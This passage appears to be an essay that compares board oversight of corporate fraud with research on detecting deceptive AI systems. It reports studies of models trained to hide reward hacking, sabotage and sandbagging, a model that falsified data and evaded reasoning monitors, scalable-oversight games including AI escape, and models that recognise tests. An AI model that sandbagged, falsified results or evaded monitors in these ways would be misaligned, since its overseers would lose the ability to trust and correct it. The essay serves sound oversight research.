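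*Effective methods for detecting fraudulent financial reporting* describes how 24 experienced auditors said they had found frauds. The methods that worked repeatedly included comparing figures, inspecting particular documents, getting confirmation from outsiders and following up tips from suppliers. All of these use evidence other than the executive's manner. The interviews were about successes, so they don't show how often the same methods fail.

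The difference can be large. Suppose that an honest company can produce a proper document for a given entry 95 per cent of the time, and a fraudulent one only 10 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) Among 1,000 companies, 100 of them fraudulent, 90 fraudulent companies and 45 honest ones would fail the test:

90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 67 per cent

An accusation based on a missing document would be right two times in three, compared with about one time in eight for one based on listening to the executive. But checking for the document is useless if the executive can forge it, as Holmes did with the drug companies' reports.

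Detecting lies is also easier in some ways in an experiment than in a company. The judges know that some of the speakers are lying, whereas a director usually has to become suspicious without that hint. The judges can also say what they think, because the people they accuse don't pay them and can't have them replaced. Auditors have the right to demand proof, but using that right can be expensive, and Andersen kept signing WorldCom's accounts without seeing the ledger.

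## Economic theory of overseers who know less

The directors of all three companies had the right to demand proof but seldom did. Economists have shown that an overseer who seldom demands proof may be acting sensibly, up to a point. They call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. They study what happens when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. Their models leave out most of what happens in a real company, but they make it easier to see which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

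### Why a board approves what it has not checked

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper's first example of a principal and an agent is a board of directors and its management.

In their model, several projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and at least one would be a disaster. The principal has a probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, which depends on her effort, and the agent has a probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she chooses her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree.

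An uninformed principal who chose for herself might pick the disaster, and if she refused every proposal she would get nothing. She therefore does best to approve whatever the agent proposes. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose that *E* is 0.1, *e* is 0.9 and α is 0.6. Approving unchecked proposals gives the overseer about 0.59*B*, while rejecting them would give her 0.1*B*. The agent's proposal decides the outcome 81 per cent of the time, although she could legally overrule him every time.

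Investigating more can even make her worse off, because an agent who expects to be overruled works less to find good projects. If she doubles *E* to 0.2 and *e* drops to 0.8 in response, her expected payoff falls slightly, to about 0.58*B*, and she has also spent more effort.

Anything that makes it harder for the principal to investigate gives the agent more real authority. Aghion and Tirole give overload and urgency as examples, and note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. Enron's directors, who held only a few short meetings a year, fit this description well.

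But the argument assumes that the agent's favourite project does the principal no harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider what happens if it might. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence that rules out the harmful projects. This is better advice for a board worried about fraud than the main result is. Suppose that one unchecked proposal in ten is part of a fraud, that an honest proposal gains the company 1, and that a fraudulent one loses it *x*. Approving without evidence pays only if

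0.9 × 1 > 0.1 × *x*

so *x* has to be less than 9. A fraud that could destroy the company easily fails this test. Nor does the theory excuse WorldCom's loans to Ebbers, because the directors there already had the information they needed.

### When silence counts against the speaker

Whether a principal should trust an agent's report depends on whether she can verify it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie about them. Buyers should then assume that anything he withholds is bad.

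Suppose that a laboratory's machine passes 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its quality checks, each equally likely, and that the executive can either show the director the genuine records or say nothing. If the director took silence to mean an average machine, at 50 per cent, executives with 75 or 100 would show their records. Silence would then come only from those with 0, 25 or 50, whose average is 25, so the executive with 50 would show his records too. That would leave 0 and 25, whose average is 12.5, so the executive with 25 would also show his. Only an executive whose machine failed every check would stay silent, and the director could infer that result from his silence.

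This result holds only if the director knows that the records exist. If half of all executives have no records, a silent one may have nothing to show. Executives whose records show 0 or 25 per cent can then hide among the honest ones who have none, and the director's best estimate for a silent executive is about 39 per cent.

### When talk is cheap

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case in 1982. In their model, the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) restates their result in a form that is easy to calculate with.

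Suppose a project's true quality is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the executive wants the director to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. If she believed the exact figures he reported, he would add 10 to each. If she subtracted 10 to correct for this, he would add 20, and soon she could learn nothing from exact figures.

He can still credibly tell her whether the score is above or below 30. She will assume 65 if he says "above" and 15 if he says "below", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true score is exactly 30, he wants her to believe it is 40, which is 25 points from either answer, so he is indifferent. If the score is lower, he prefers her to believe 15, and if it is higher, he prefers 65, so he tells the truth.

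In general, let *g* be the speaker's bias as a fraction of the whole scale. The largest number of grades he can credibly distinguish is the smallest whole number that is at least

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*g*)

| Speaker's bias, in points out of 100 | Grades he can credibly report | Listener's typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 25 or more | 1 (so he conveys nothing) | 29 |

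As an executive's interests diverge from a director's, his reports to her lose most of their detail well before those interests become directly opposed.

Enron's board came closest to Milgrom's conditions. When the chief accounting officer said that Andersen was "fine" with LJM2, a director could have checked this by calling Andersen. But the directors apparently didn't know that Andersen also wrote yearly risk assessments of Enron, so they couldn't infer anything from not being shown one.

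At WorldCom, Sullivan's figures were cheap talk to the directors, because only someone with the ledger could check them. His auditors at Andersen, however, knew that WorldCom was withholding the ledger, and silence should count most heavily against a speaker when the listener knows that information is being withheld. Cynthia Cooper's internal auditors drew the right conclusion in June 2002, when Myers had no documents to show them.

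Holmes's claims to Theranos's board were also cheap talk, but some looked verified because she had put drug companies' logos on Theranos's own reports. Milgrom's argument fails if the speaker can forge the evidence. It would have applied again if the board had called Pfizer to check.

In both models the listener knows what the speaker wants and discounts his words accordingly. A director who reasoned this way would have learned almost nothing from Holmes but would not have been deceived. The models therefore better explain why an executive's reports may be uninformative than why directors believed them. Theranos's directors seem to have misjudged how far Holmes's interests differed from theirs, or to have assumed that somebody else had checked her claims.

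### Tough boards may hear less

An agent may also want to keep the principal from learning things. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal chooses her favourite project, which gives the agent only a fraction β of what he would get from his favourite. If she stays uninformed, he gets his favourite whenever he has found it, which happens with probability *e*. He therefore gains from helping her investigate only if β is greater than *e*. An executive who nearly always knows his business has an *e* close to 1, so he will help the board investigate only if his interests almost coincide with the board's.

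Adams and Ferreira applied a similar idea to boards that both advise the chief executive and monitor him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors also become better at overruling him. The more independent the directors are, the more easily they can overrule him, so above some level of independence he stops sharing. In the version published in 2007, they conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

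The cut-off depends on how much the chief executive values control. Let *b* be that value, *V* the variance left in his estimate after he gets good advice, and *M* the variance without it. He shares his information only if the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is no more than

(*M* − *V*) / (*V*(*b* − *V*))

With a bias of 10 points in 100 as before, *M* is 0.083 and *V* is 0.031 (the squares of the typical errors in the table, as fractions of the scale). The chief executive will share his information with a board whose independence is up to 0.86 if *b* is 2, but only up to 0.43 if *b* is 4. Once control matters enough to him, shareholders usually do better to choose a fully independent board, even though he won't share his information with it. But if he is nearly certain to be the only one with the information, a tough board could do little by itself, so in this model shareholders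 always choose a board friendly enough for him to share it.

Applying that exception to fraud would be dangerous. WorldCom's board was very friendly, yet Ebbers and Sullivan did not confide in it. An executive who risks prison has a very large *b*, which pushes the cut-off close to zero. The chief executive in the model also either tells the truth about what he knows or says nothing, whereas Sullivan gave his directors false figures. A friendly board may encourage an honest executive to discuss a doubtful acquisition, but it is unlikely to get an executive to confess to fraud.

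Splitting the two jobs between different people avoids some of this conflict. Adams and Ferreira suggest that the separate supervisory boards in some European countries do this, and that audit committees do it to a lesser extent.

### Supervisors who side with the agent

A principal who cannot check the agent herself can pay a supervisor to do it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal version 1986), Tirole asked what happens if the supervisor and the agent can make secret deals. One of his examples is an auditor who examines a takeover target.

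If the supervisor and the agent can't make secret deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and reward or punish the agent according to the report. But suppose a clean report is worth 100 to the agent. He can do the supervisor a favour worth 20 in return for one, and both come out ahead. To prevent this, the principal has to make an honest report worth more than 100 to the supervisor, since the agent would offer favours worth up to that much. In Tirole's most extreme case, where the principal can observe nothing about the quality of the work except through the supervisor, she gains nothing by hiring one. If she eventually sees some result linked to the true quality, she can do better by making the supervisor's pay depend on it.

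Tirole expected most of these favours to be something other than money. Consulting contracts could be such favours, though there is no proof that Andersen's were. He also argued that long relationships make secret deals easier to enforce, because each side can repay the other later. This is a reason to rotate audit partners, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor not to investigate at all. It concludes that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is cheap and likely to find something. Andersen's audit of WorldCom met neither condition, but WorldCom didn't need such a deal because investigating further was already against Andersen's short-term interest.

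### How much checking is enough

Aghion and Tirole's warning that checking discourages initiative does not apply to embezzlement or tax evasion, because both sides know in advance that these are wrong. They point out that more checking in such cases makes the agent behave better.

Suppose that a false report gains the agent 10 if the principal misses it and costs him 40 if she catches it, compared with an honest report. If *q* is the chance that she catches it, he gains from lying when

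10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* > 0

which means when *q* is below 0.2. She therefore needs a better than 20 per cent chance of catching each false report.

That chance is the share of reports she checks multiplied by the share of false reports that a check catches. If a check catches 80 per cent of them, she needs to check only slightly more than a quarter of all reports, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If a check catches 10 per cent, she cannot deter him even by checking every report. He would still expect to gain

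10 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = 5

She could raise the penalty above 90, if she has the power to impose it, or use several different checks. If each catches 10 per cent of false reports independently of the others, two together catch 19 per cent, just short of what she needs, and three catch 27 per cent. But if all three use figures that the agent controls, they will tend to miss the same lies, and the second and third will add little.

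Deterrence also depends on what happens to an agent who tells the truth. If the executive would lose 30 by honestly reporting a bad quarter, lying is the better choice unless the chance of getting caught is above (10 + 30)/50, or 80 per cent. The check that deterred lying when used on a quarter of reports would then fail even if the principal used it on every one. Ebbers's debts could have made an honest report of a bad quarter very expensive for him. A board can therefore deter some lies by reducing what executives lose when they report bad news.

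False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an honest agent who expects to be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest. In Bond and DePaulo's collection of experiments, people listening to a speaker called 47 per cent of lies false, but also 39 per cent of truths. A principal who punished agents on this basis would leave a liar with an expected loss of 13.5, and an honest agent with a loss of 15.6:

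10 × 0.53 − 40 × 0.47 = −13.5

−40 × 0.39 = −15.6

The honest agent would do better to lie, so an overseer's impression is a poor basis for punishment.

### Does the problem get worse as the ability gap widens?

The three boards faced executives who knew more than they did but were not vastly more intelligent. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra explains a worry about advanced AI with an analogy in which the difference in ability is much larger. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask for help and cannot read a CV or ask for references, so can only interview the candidates or give them a trial.

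Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. Some candidates are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes. The child could ask candidates to explain their plans, but would not know which plan was good. If the child hired the adult whose decisions most resembled the child's own, that adult would run the company like an eight-year-old. In a trial period, a schemer would behave perfectly until he had the job. Cotra thinks people who train a very capable AI model may be in a similar position, because they mostly select it by its outward behaviour and understand little of how it works inside.

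The comparison depends heavily on what the child is not allowed to do. Real directors can call a former employer or hire an accountant, and people overseeing AI systems can use other AI systems as checkers. Cotra reports that optimists expect these systems to keep one another honest if people reward them for exposing misconduct, while pessimists expect them to cooperate against humans. Tirole asked a similar question about supervisors and agents, and his answer depends on which favours the two can secretly exchange.

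The economist Robin Hanson had earlier used the example of a child ruler to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who feared that people would gradually lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals or their own influence. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) wrote that economists had not found cleverer agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet these agents extract only modest "agency rents", meaning what an agent gains because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson suspected that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers would be better off if the advisers were more capable.

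Much depends on the phrase "other things being equal". Hanson's own list of what makes agency problems harder includes hidden information, hidden actions and agents who can coordinate easily. A more capable agent might be better at both hiding and coordinating. In the checking model, intelligence by itself doesn't help an agent who faces a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, and a perfectly rational agent will be honest. But intelligence may lower the share of lies that a check catches. If that share falls from 80 per cent to 40, the principal has to check half of all reports instead of a quarter. At 20 per cent, the agent is indifferent between lying and honesty even if she checks every report, and below that no amount of checking deters lying.

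Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, challenged a different assumption in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). He wrote that agents betray their principals "to the utmost" when they can get away with it. On his view, agency losses are modest because courts and rivals punish abuse, but people cannot count on institutions to punish a powerful AI. If nobody can impose the penalty of 40, the agent gains by lying, no matter how good the checks are.

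In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) searched the economic literature widely and consulted economists to see whether economics could settle the argument. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Models of mismatched ability usually have a clever firm exploiting a confused individual. Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change its conclusions, so results about employees may not carry over to AI systems.

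They saw a particular difficulty with accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that its owner never imagined it could do. Most economic models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Economists can build models without that assumption, but the outcome then follows almost directly from what they assume the principal has overlooked. No one can use such a model to find out whether a real overseer has overlooked something.

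Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect unusually high agency rents. He feared that AI systems would accumulate ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence. These models do not cover that scenario, and Carlier and Davidson did not conclude that the literature supports him. New models could still help estimate how large the rents would be. More complex tasks would tend to raise them, while competition between AI systems that are easy to copy would lower them.

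Hanson replied in the comments that anybody can dismiss any theory by saying its assumptions might be wrong. He added that real employers often don't know what their employees could do, so either economists' models already capture such cases well enough or somebody should show that better models would teach us something. Carlier and Davidson conceded that a sudden, enormous gap in intelligence would break with past experience, which counts somewhat against expecting one. But Hanson's argument from the literature is weaker than his count of 234,000 papers suggests, because so few of them examine the case in dispute.

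Their own claim that people would promptly stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement also drew doubts in the comments. The failures at the three companies support those doubts. Investors, customers and directors kept dealing with Holmes for years because they didn't know she was deceiving them.

Another comment under Hanson's article described an early experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the wishes of the person they were acting for. The conflict of interest was therefore real, but the more capable GPT-4 differed mainly in sticking more rigidly to its earlier training, which does not clearly favour either side. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argued that economists had already defined some of the covert behaviour that AI researchers call scheming, and that economists'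 tools for designing incentives should apply to it. Those tools usually require the principal to predict how the agent will respond to each rule. That is a reasonable assumption for a salesman on commission, but a doubtful one for an agent much better at finding loopholes than the principal is at imagining them.

Lack of information and lack of ability also need different remedies. WorldCom's internal auditors mostly needed access to the ledger, whereas most of Theranos's directors would also have needed an expert to read the laboratory's records. If an agent is capable enough, there may be no human expert who can check its work. Economists cannot derive from theory how quickly checks become less effective as the gap in ability between overseer and agent widens, but researchers have begun to measure this with AI models of different abilities.

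## Experiments on detecting deception by AI systems

AI researchers can train or instruct a model to deceive, give it to an overseer who does not know what they did, and count how often the overseer detects the deception. They therefore know how many deceptions the overseer missed, whereas nobody knows how many go undetected at companies.

Someone who oversees an AI model can do several things that WorldCom's board could not do with Scott Sullivan. She can give thousands of identical copies of the model the same task, without any copy learning what the others did. She can also log everything the model reads, writes and does, and examine the numbers inside it while it works.

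Copies are especially useful for catching rare misconduct. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, an overseer who ran the task only 100 times would have had about a 16 per cent chance of seeing any falsification.

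In other ways, a researcher testing a model for deception is worse off than a board. An auditor could guess where Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, might hide costs because people want familiar things, such as money, status and staying out of prison. A model's aims come from its training and may be nothing like a person's. No court can imprison a model. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but nobody knows whether that prospect deters it. A model also has no colleagues who might write to a regulator, as Erika Cheung did at Theranos. Other copies of the same model are a poor substitute because they had the same training and so may have the same aims.

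### Auditing games with human auditors

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden goal or behaviour and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues described one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model the aim of "reward hacking", which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what people wanted, and trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four auditing teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

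Three successes out of four is encouraging, but a sample this small is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The game also included no harmless models, so it did not measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the checks that the AI company Anthropic runs before it releases its Claude models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

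He classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result once in 32 attempts on average, so he was probably not just lucky. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the two harmless models.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two. Their average scores also looked much like those of the harmless models, because milder problems in many of the other conversations obscured the sabotage. Executives at WorldCom kept bad news from the directors, whereas here it was lost without anyone hiding it. Bowman recovered it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

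The saboteurs were fairly easy to detect because nobody had trained them to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. But the harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the comparison harder. The automated auditor would have succeeded by itself if it had compared the saboteurs with the commercial models instead.

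Auditors find it harder to catch a model that sandbags, meaning that it conceals an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave each sandbagging model a password that restored its performance. With the password, the model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task, which proved that it had the ability. They also included harmless models, to penalise auditors who suspected every model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only question the models and read their answers could not pick out the sandbaggers, whose wrong answers can look exactly like honest mistakes.

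### Automated auditors

Human auditors are scarce, and they can play each game only once because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI auditors that can play repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported that one of these found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game larger and harder. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, with one model for each combination, or 56 in all. Their auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. They counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, and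 repeated each audit 16 times.

| What the AI auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus results from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus answers it could start for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus the model's continuations of unfinished text | 58.0% |

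The last three tools make the model write something other than an ordinary reply, which can bring out things it has learned to leave out of its replies. They worked only when a second AI model supplied many varied prompts. When the auditor had to come up with its own prompts, it did no better than with conversation alone. In two-thirds of the audits where the auditor could ask the model to continue a text, it never did. Enron's directors likewise didn't use their right to call Andersen.

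The standard tests made matters slightly worse by distracting the auditor. With them, it asked the model only about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these audits it used those questions to pursue ideas from the test results. Human auditors in Luippold's experiment also missed errors when managers directed their attention elsewhere, although here the distraction was unintentional.

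One hidden behaviour resembles the special arrangements that Theranos made for important visitors. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditor rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, because the auditor seldom claimed to work at Anthropic. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked there, which gave the auditor the idea to test this. It then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

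The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of audits in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. Nobody knows which group would be most like a model that became deceptive by accident.

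These success rates are generous in one respect, because the auditor needed only one of its ten guesses to be right and, with all 56 models hiding something, false alarms did not count against it. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available in late 2026. A better auditor might use the tools more skilfully, though it would presumably have to examine better deceivers too.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

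A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to choose what to write next. Researchers can compare the numbers from honest and deceptive answers and look for a pattern that separates them. A reliable detector based on such a pattern would be a much better way to detect deception than watching an executive's face.

Related tools have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor five tools that read or altered a model's internal states. In one of the easier groups of models, the tools raised the auditor's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. In the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

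One tool sorted the numbers into recognisable topics. When a model was hiding its opposition to AI regulation, topics such as government and regulation kept appearing, which helped the auditor find the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits when it simply had the model continue varied pieces of text.

Another tool pushed the models' internal numbers towards a pattern associated with honesty. This reduced the auditor's success rate across all models from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the auditor wasted time on them.

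These tools give an auditor leads to follow, whereas a deception detector would have to judge whether a model is deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot yet tell whether such a detector works. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they have too few of the kind that matters most. All three work at Google DeepMind, which would gain much from a working detector.

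The main concern is strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to make the other players believe something false. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, the model is probably more like the dog than the poker player, and a detector that catches it may miss strategic deception.

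A model that gives a false answer in a test may also be playing a role rather than trying to deceive the people testing it. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent at a facility with a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it wrote its answer as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When the researchers asked it who was likely to have written prompts of this kind, it very often named AI safety researchers.

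Instructions can change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it continued to identify as Qwen under most questioning. A researcher might label this a lie, though the model seems to have accepted the new identity.

Some models write that they intend to mislead someone, so researchers can label these cases as deception fairly confidently. But a detector tested only on such cases might work only when the model states its intent, and an overseer could catch that deception by reading what the model wrote.

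The shortage of examples matters because a useful detector has to be extremely accurate. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers. The share of its alarms that are correct is

0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one honest answer in 11,000. To check that rate, researchers would need tens of thousands of answers they knew were honest.

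Smith and colleagues' argument is a reason not to trust a detector's verdict, but they say that a detector with any signal at all could still help in several ways. An alarm might prompt a closer look, for instance. They also recommend changing one detail of the situation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, an overseer could ask a model the same question twice and tell it in only one case that she can check the answer. A Theranos director could not have run the same test on Elizabeth Holmes, because she would have remembered the first conversation.

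### When the deceiver is more capable than the overseer

Ajeya Cotra and Robin Hanson disagreed about whether a wider gap in ability between an agent and its overseer makes the agent harder to oversee. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models of different abilities play against each other, one as overseer and one as deceiver.

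They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the deceiver's score at a game is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

An overseer whose skill score is 400 points below the deceiver's has one chance in eleven of winning. Each model also had a score for general ability, based on a public website where people compare models' answers. The researchers drew lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used them to estimate how an overseer would do against a deceiver 400 points above it in general ability.

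| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is much worse than it looks, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

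These estimates already allow the overseer to get help from models of intermediate ability. It checks a slightly more capable model, which then checks a more capable one, and so on. Suppose that an overseer beats an equally able deceiver ten times in eleven, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Against a deceiver 400 points more able, it would win half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two checks would succeed 76 per cent of the time:

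0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58 per cent

But if the overseer catches an equally able deceiver only half the time, adding an intermediate model lowers the chance of success. A direct check succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while two checks in a row succeed about 6 per cent of the time, because both have to work. The intermediate model helps only if checking is easier than deceiving for models of equal ability. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which they may not if a model that fools the first checker then does the second check.

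The effect of a bigger capability gap varied between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable deceivers did no better than less capable ones, while more capable overseers improved. In Backdoor Code, more capable deceivers did much better, mostly because more of their programs worked. Among the flaws that worked, those written by more capable models were no harder to spot. The 10 per cent figure therefore reflects programming skill as much as deception.

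The debates lasted three rounds, and the judge could not see the text the question was about. Engels and colleagues note that, in earlier studies, a stronger model's arguments can make a weaker judge more accurate. Debate may therefore help a judge who is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not one who is much weaker. WorldCom's audit committee was in a similar position when Sullivan and the KPMG partner argued in front of it, and it could judge Sullivan's case better once he had to put it in writing.

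The models in these games deceived because the researchers told them to, and the best of them are now well behind the leading models. The estimates also assume that straight-line trends continue, which nobody has confirmed. They support the modest conclusion that a wide capability gap usually hurts the overseer, and that how much it hurts depends on the task.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. For an overseer, reading it is something like reading David Duncan's private notes on Enron's accounting. Such notes are useful because they aren't written for an overseer, and they become less useful if the writer learns to control what they reveal.

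OpenAI tests how easily a model can be monitored by giving it a task and asking a second AI model, the monitor, what the first one did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

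Monitors that saw only the reasoning and monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw only the actions did better. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote as much as Sol. But on some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its written reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently, so reading more of that reasoning would not have helped much.

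OpenAI also measured how well models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to change it to mislead a monitor.

In the more worrying tests, the models were asked to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and hide it. On a set of multiple-choice questions, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses caught almost none of either model's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

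Monitors did much better when the misconduct was conspicuous or needed a lot of thought. In a test where Astra was told to attack a computer system and did so, a monitor that saw everything caught it every time. Monitors also always caught Astra when it had to secretly solve a mathematics problem that required long reasoning. At present, an overseer has a good chance of noticing an elaborate scheme, but a poor chance of noticing a model that quietly does its job badly.

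Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. The one exception came in the attack test, where Astra became harder to catch from its reasoning when OpenAI merely told it that a monitor was reading. The same information made no clear difference in the sandbagging test.

OpenAI answers that Astra is also better behaved than Sol. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. But the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, which is less revealing in Astra's case. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40 per cent of Astra's (invented figures), the true totals would be almost the same:

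73 / 0.8 ≈ 91 for Sol

34 / 0.4 = 85 for Astra

The same difficulty affects statistics on corporate fraud. For these models, though, other tests that measured what they did support OpenAI. In simulated office work without special instructions about asking for approval, Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. Astra probably behaves better in these settings, though perhaps by less than the count of flags suggests.

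A change in design could make written reasoning even less useful. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described a method that lets Astra do part of its reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original report of the method had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited the method. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the new design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating what did.

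### Models that recognise tests

WorldCom's accountants could prepare for Andersen's tests because Andersen told them what it would examine. A test that looks artificial may give an AI model a similar warning. Apollo Research found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6 per cent.

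If a model recognised half of all tests and behaved perfectly in those, its true rate of misconduct would be double the observed rate, so Astra's 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs would become 34. That would still be rare, but the correction works only if the tests the model recognises are otherwise like the rest. It also misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. If the model recognised every test that might expose it, the observed rate would be zero whatever it did elsewhere.

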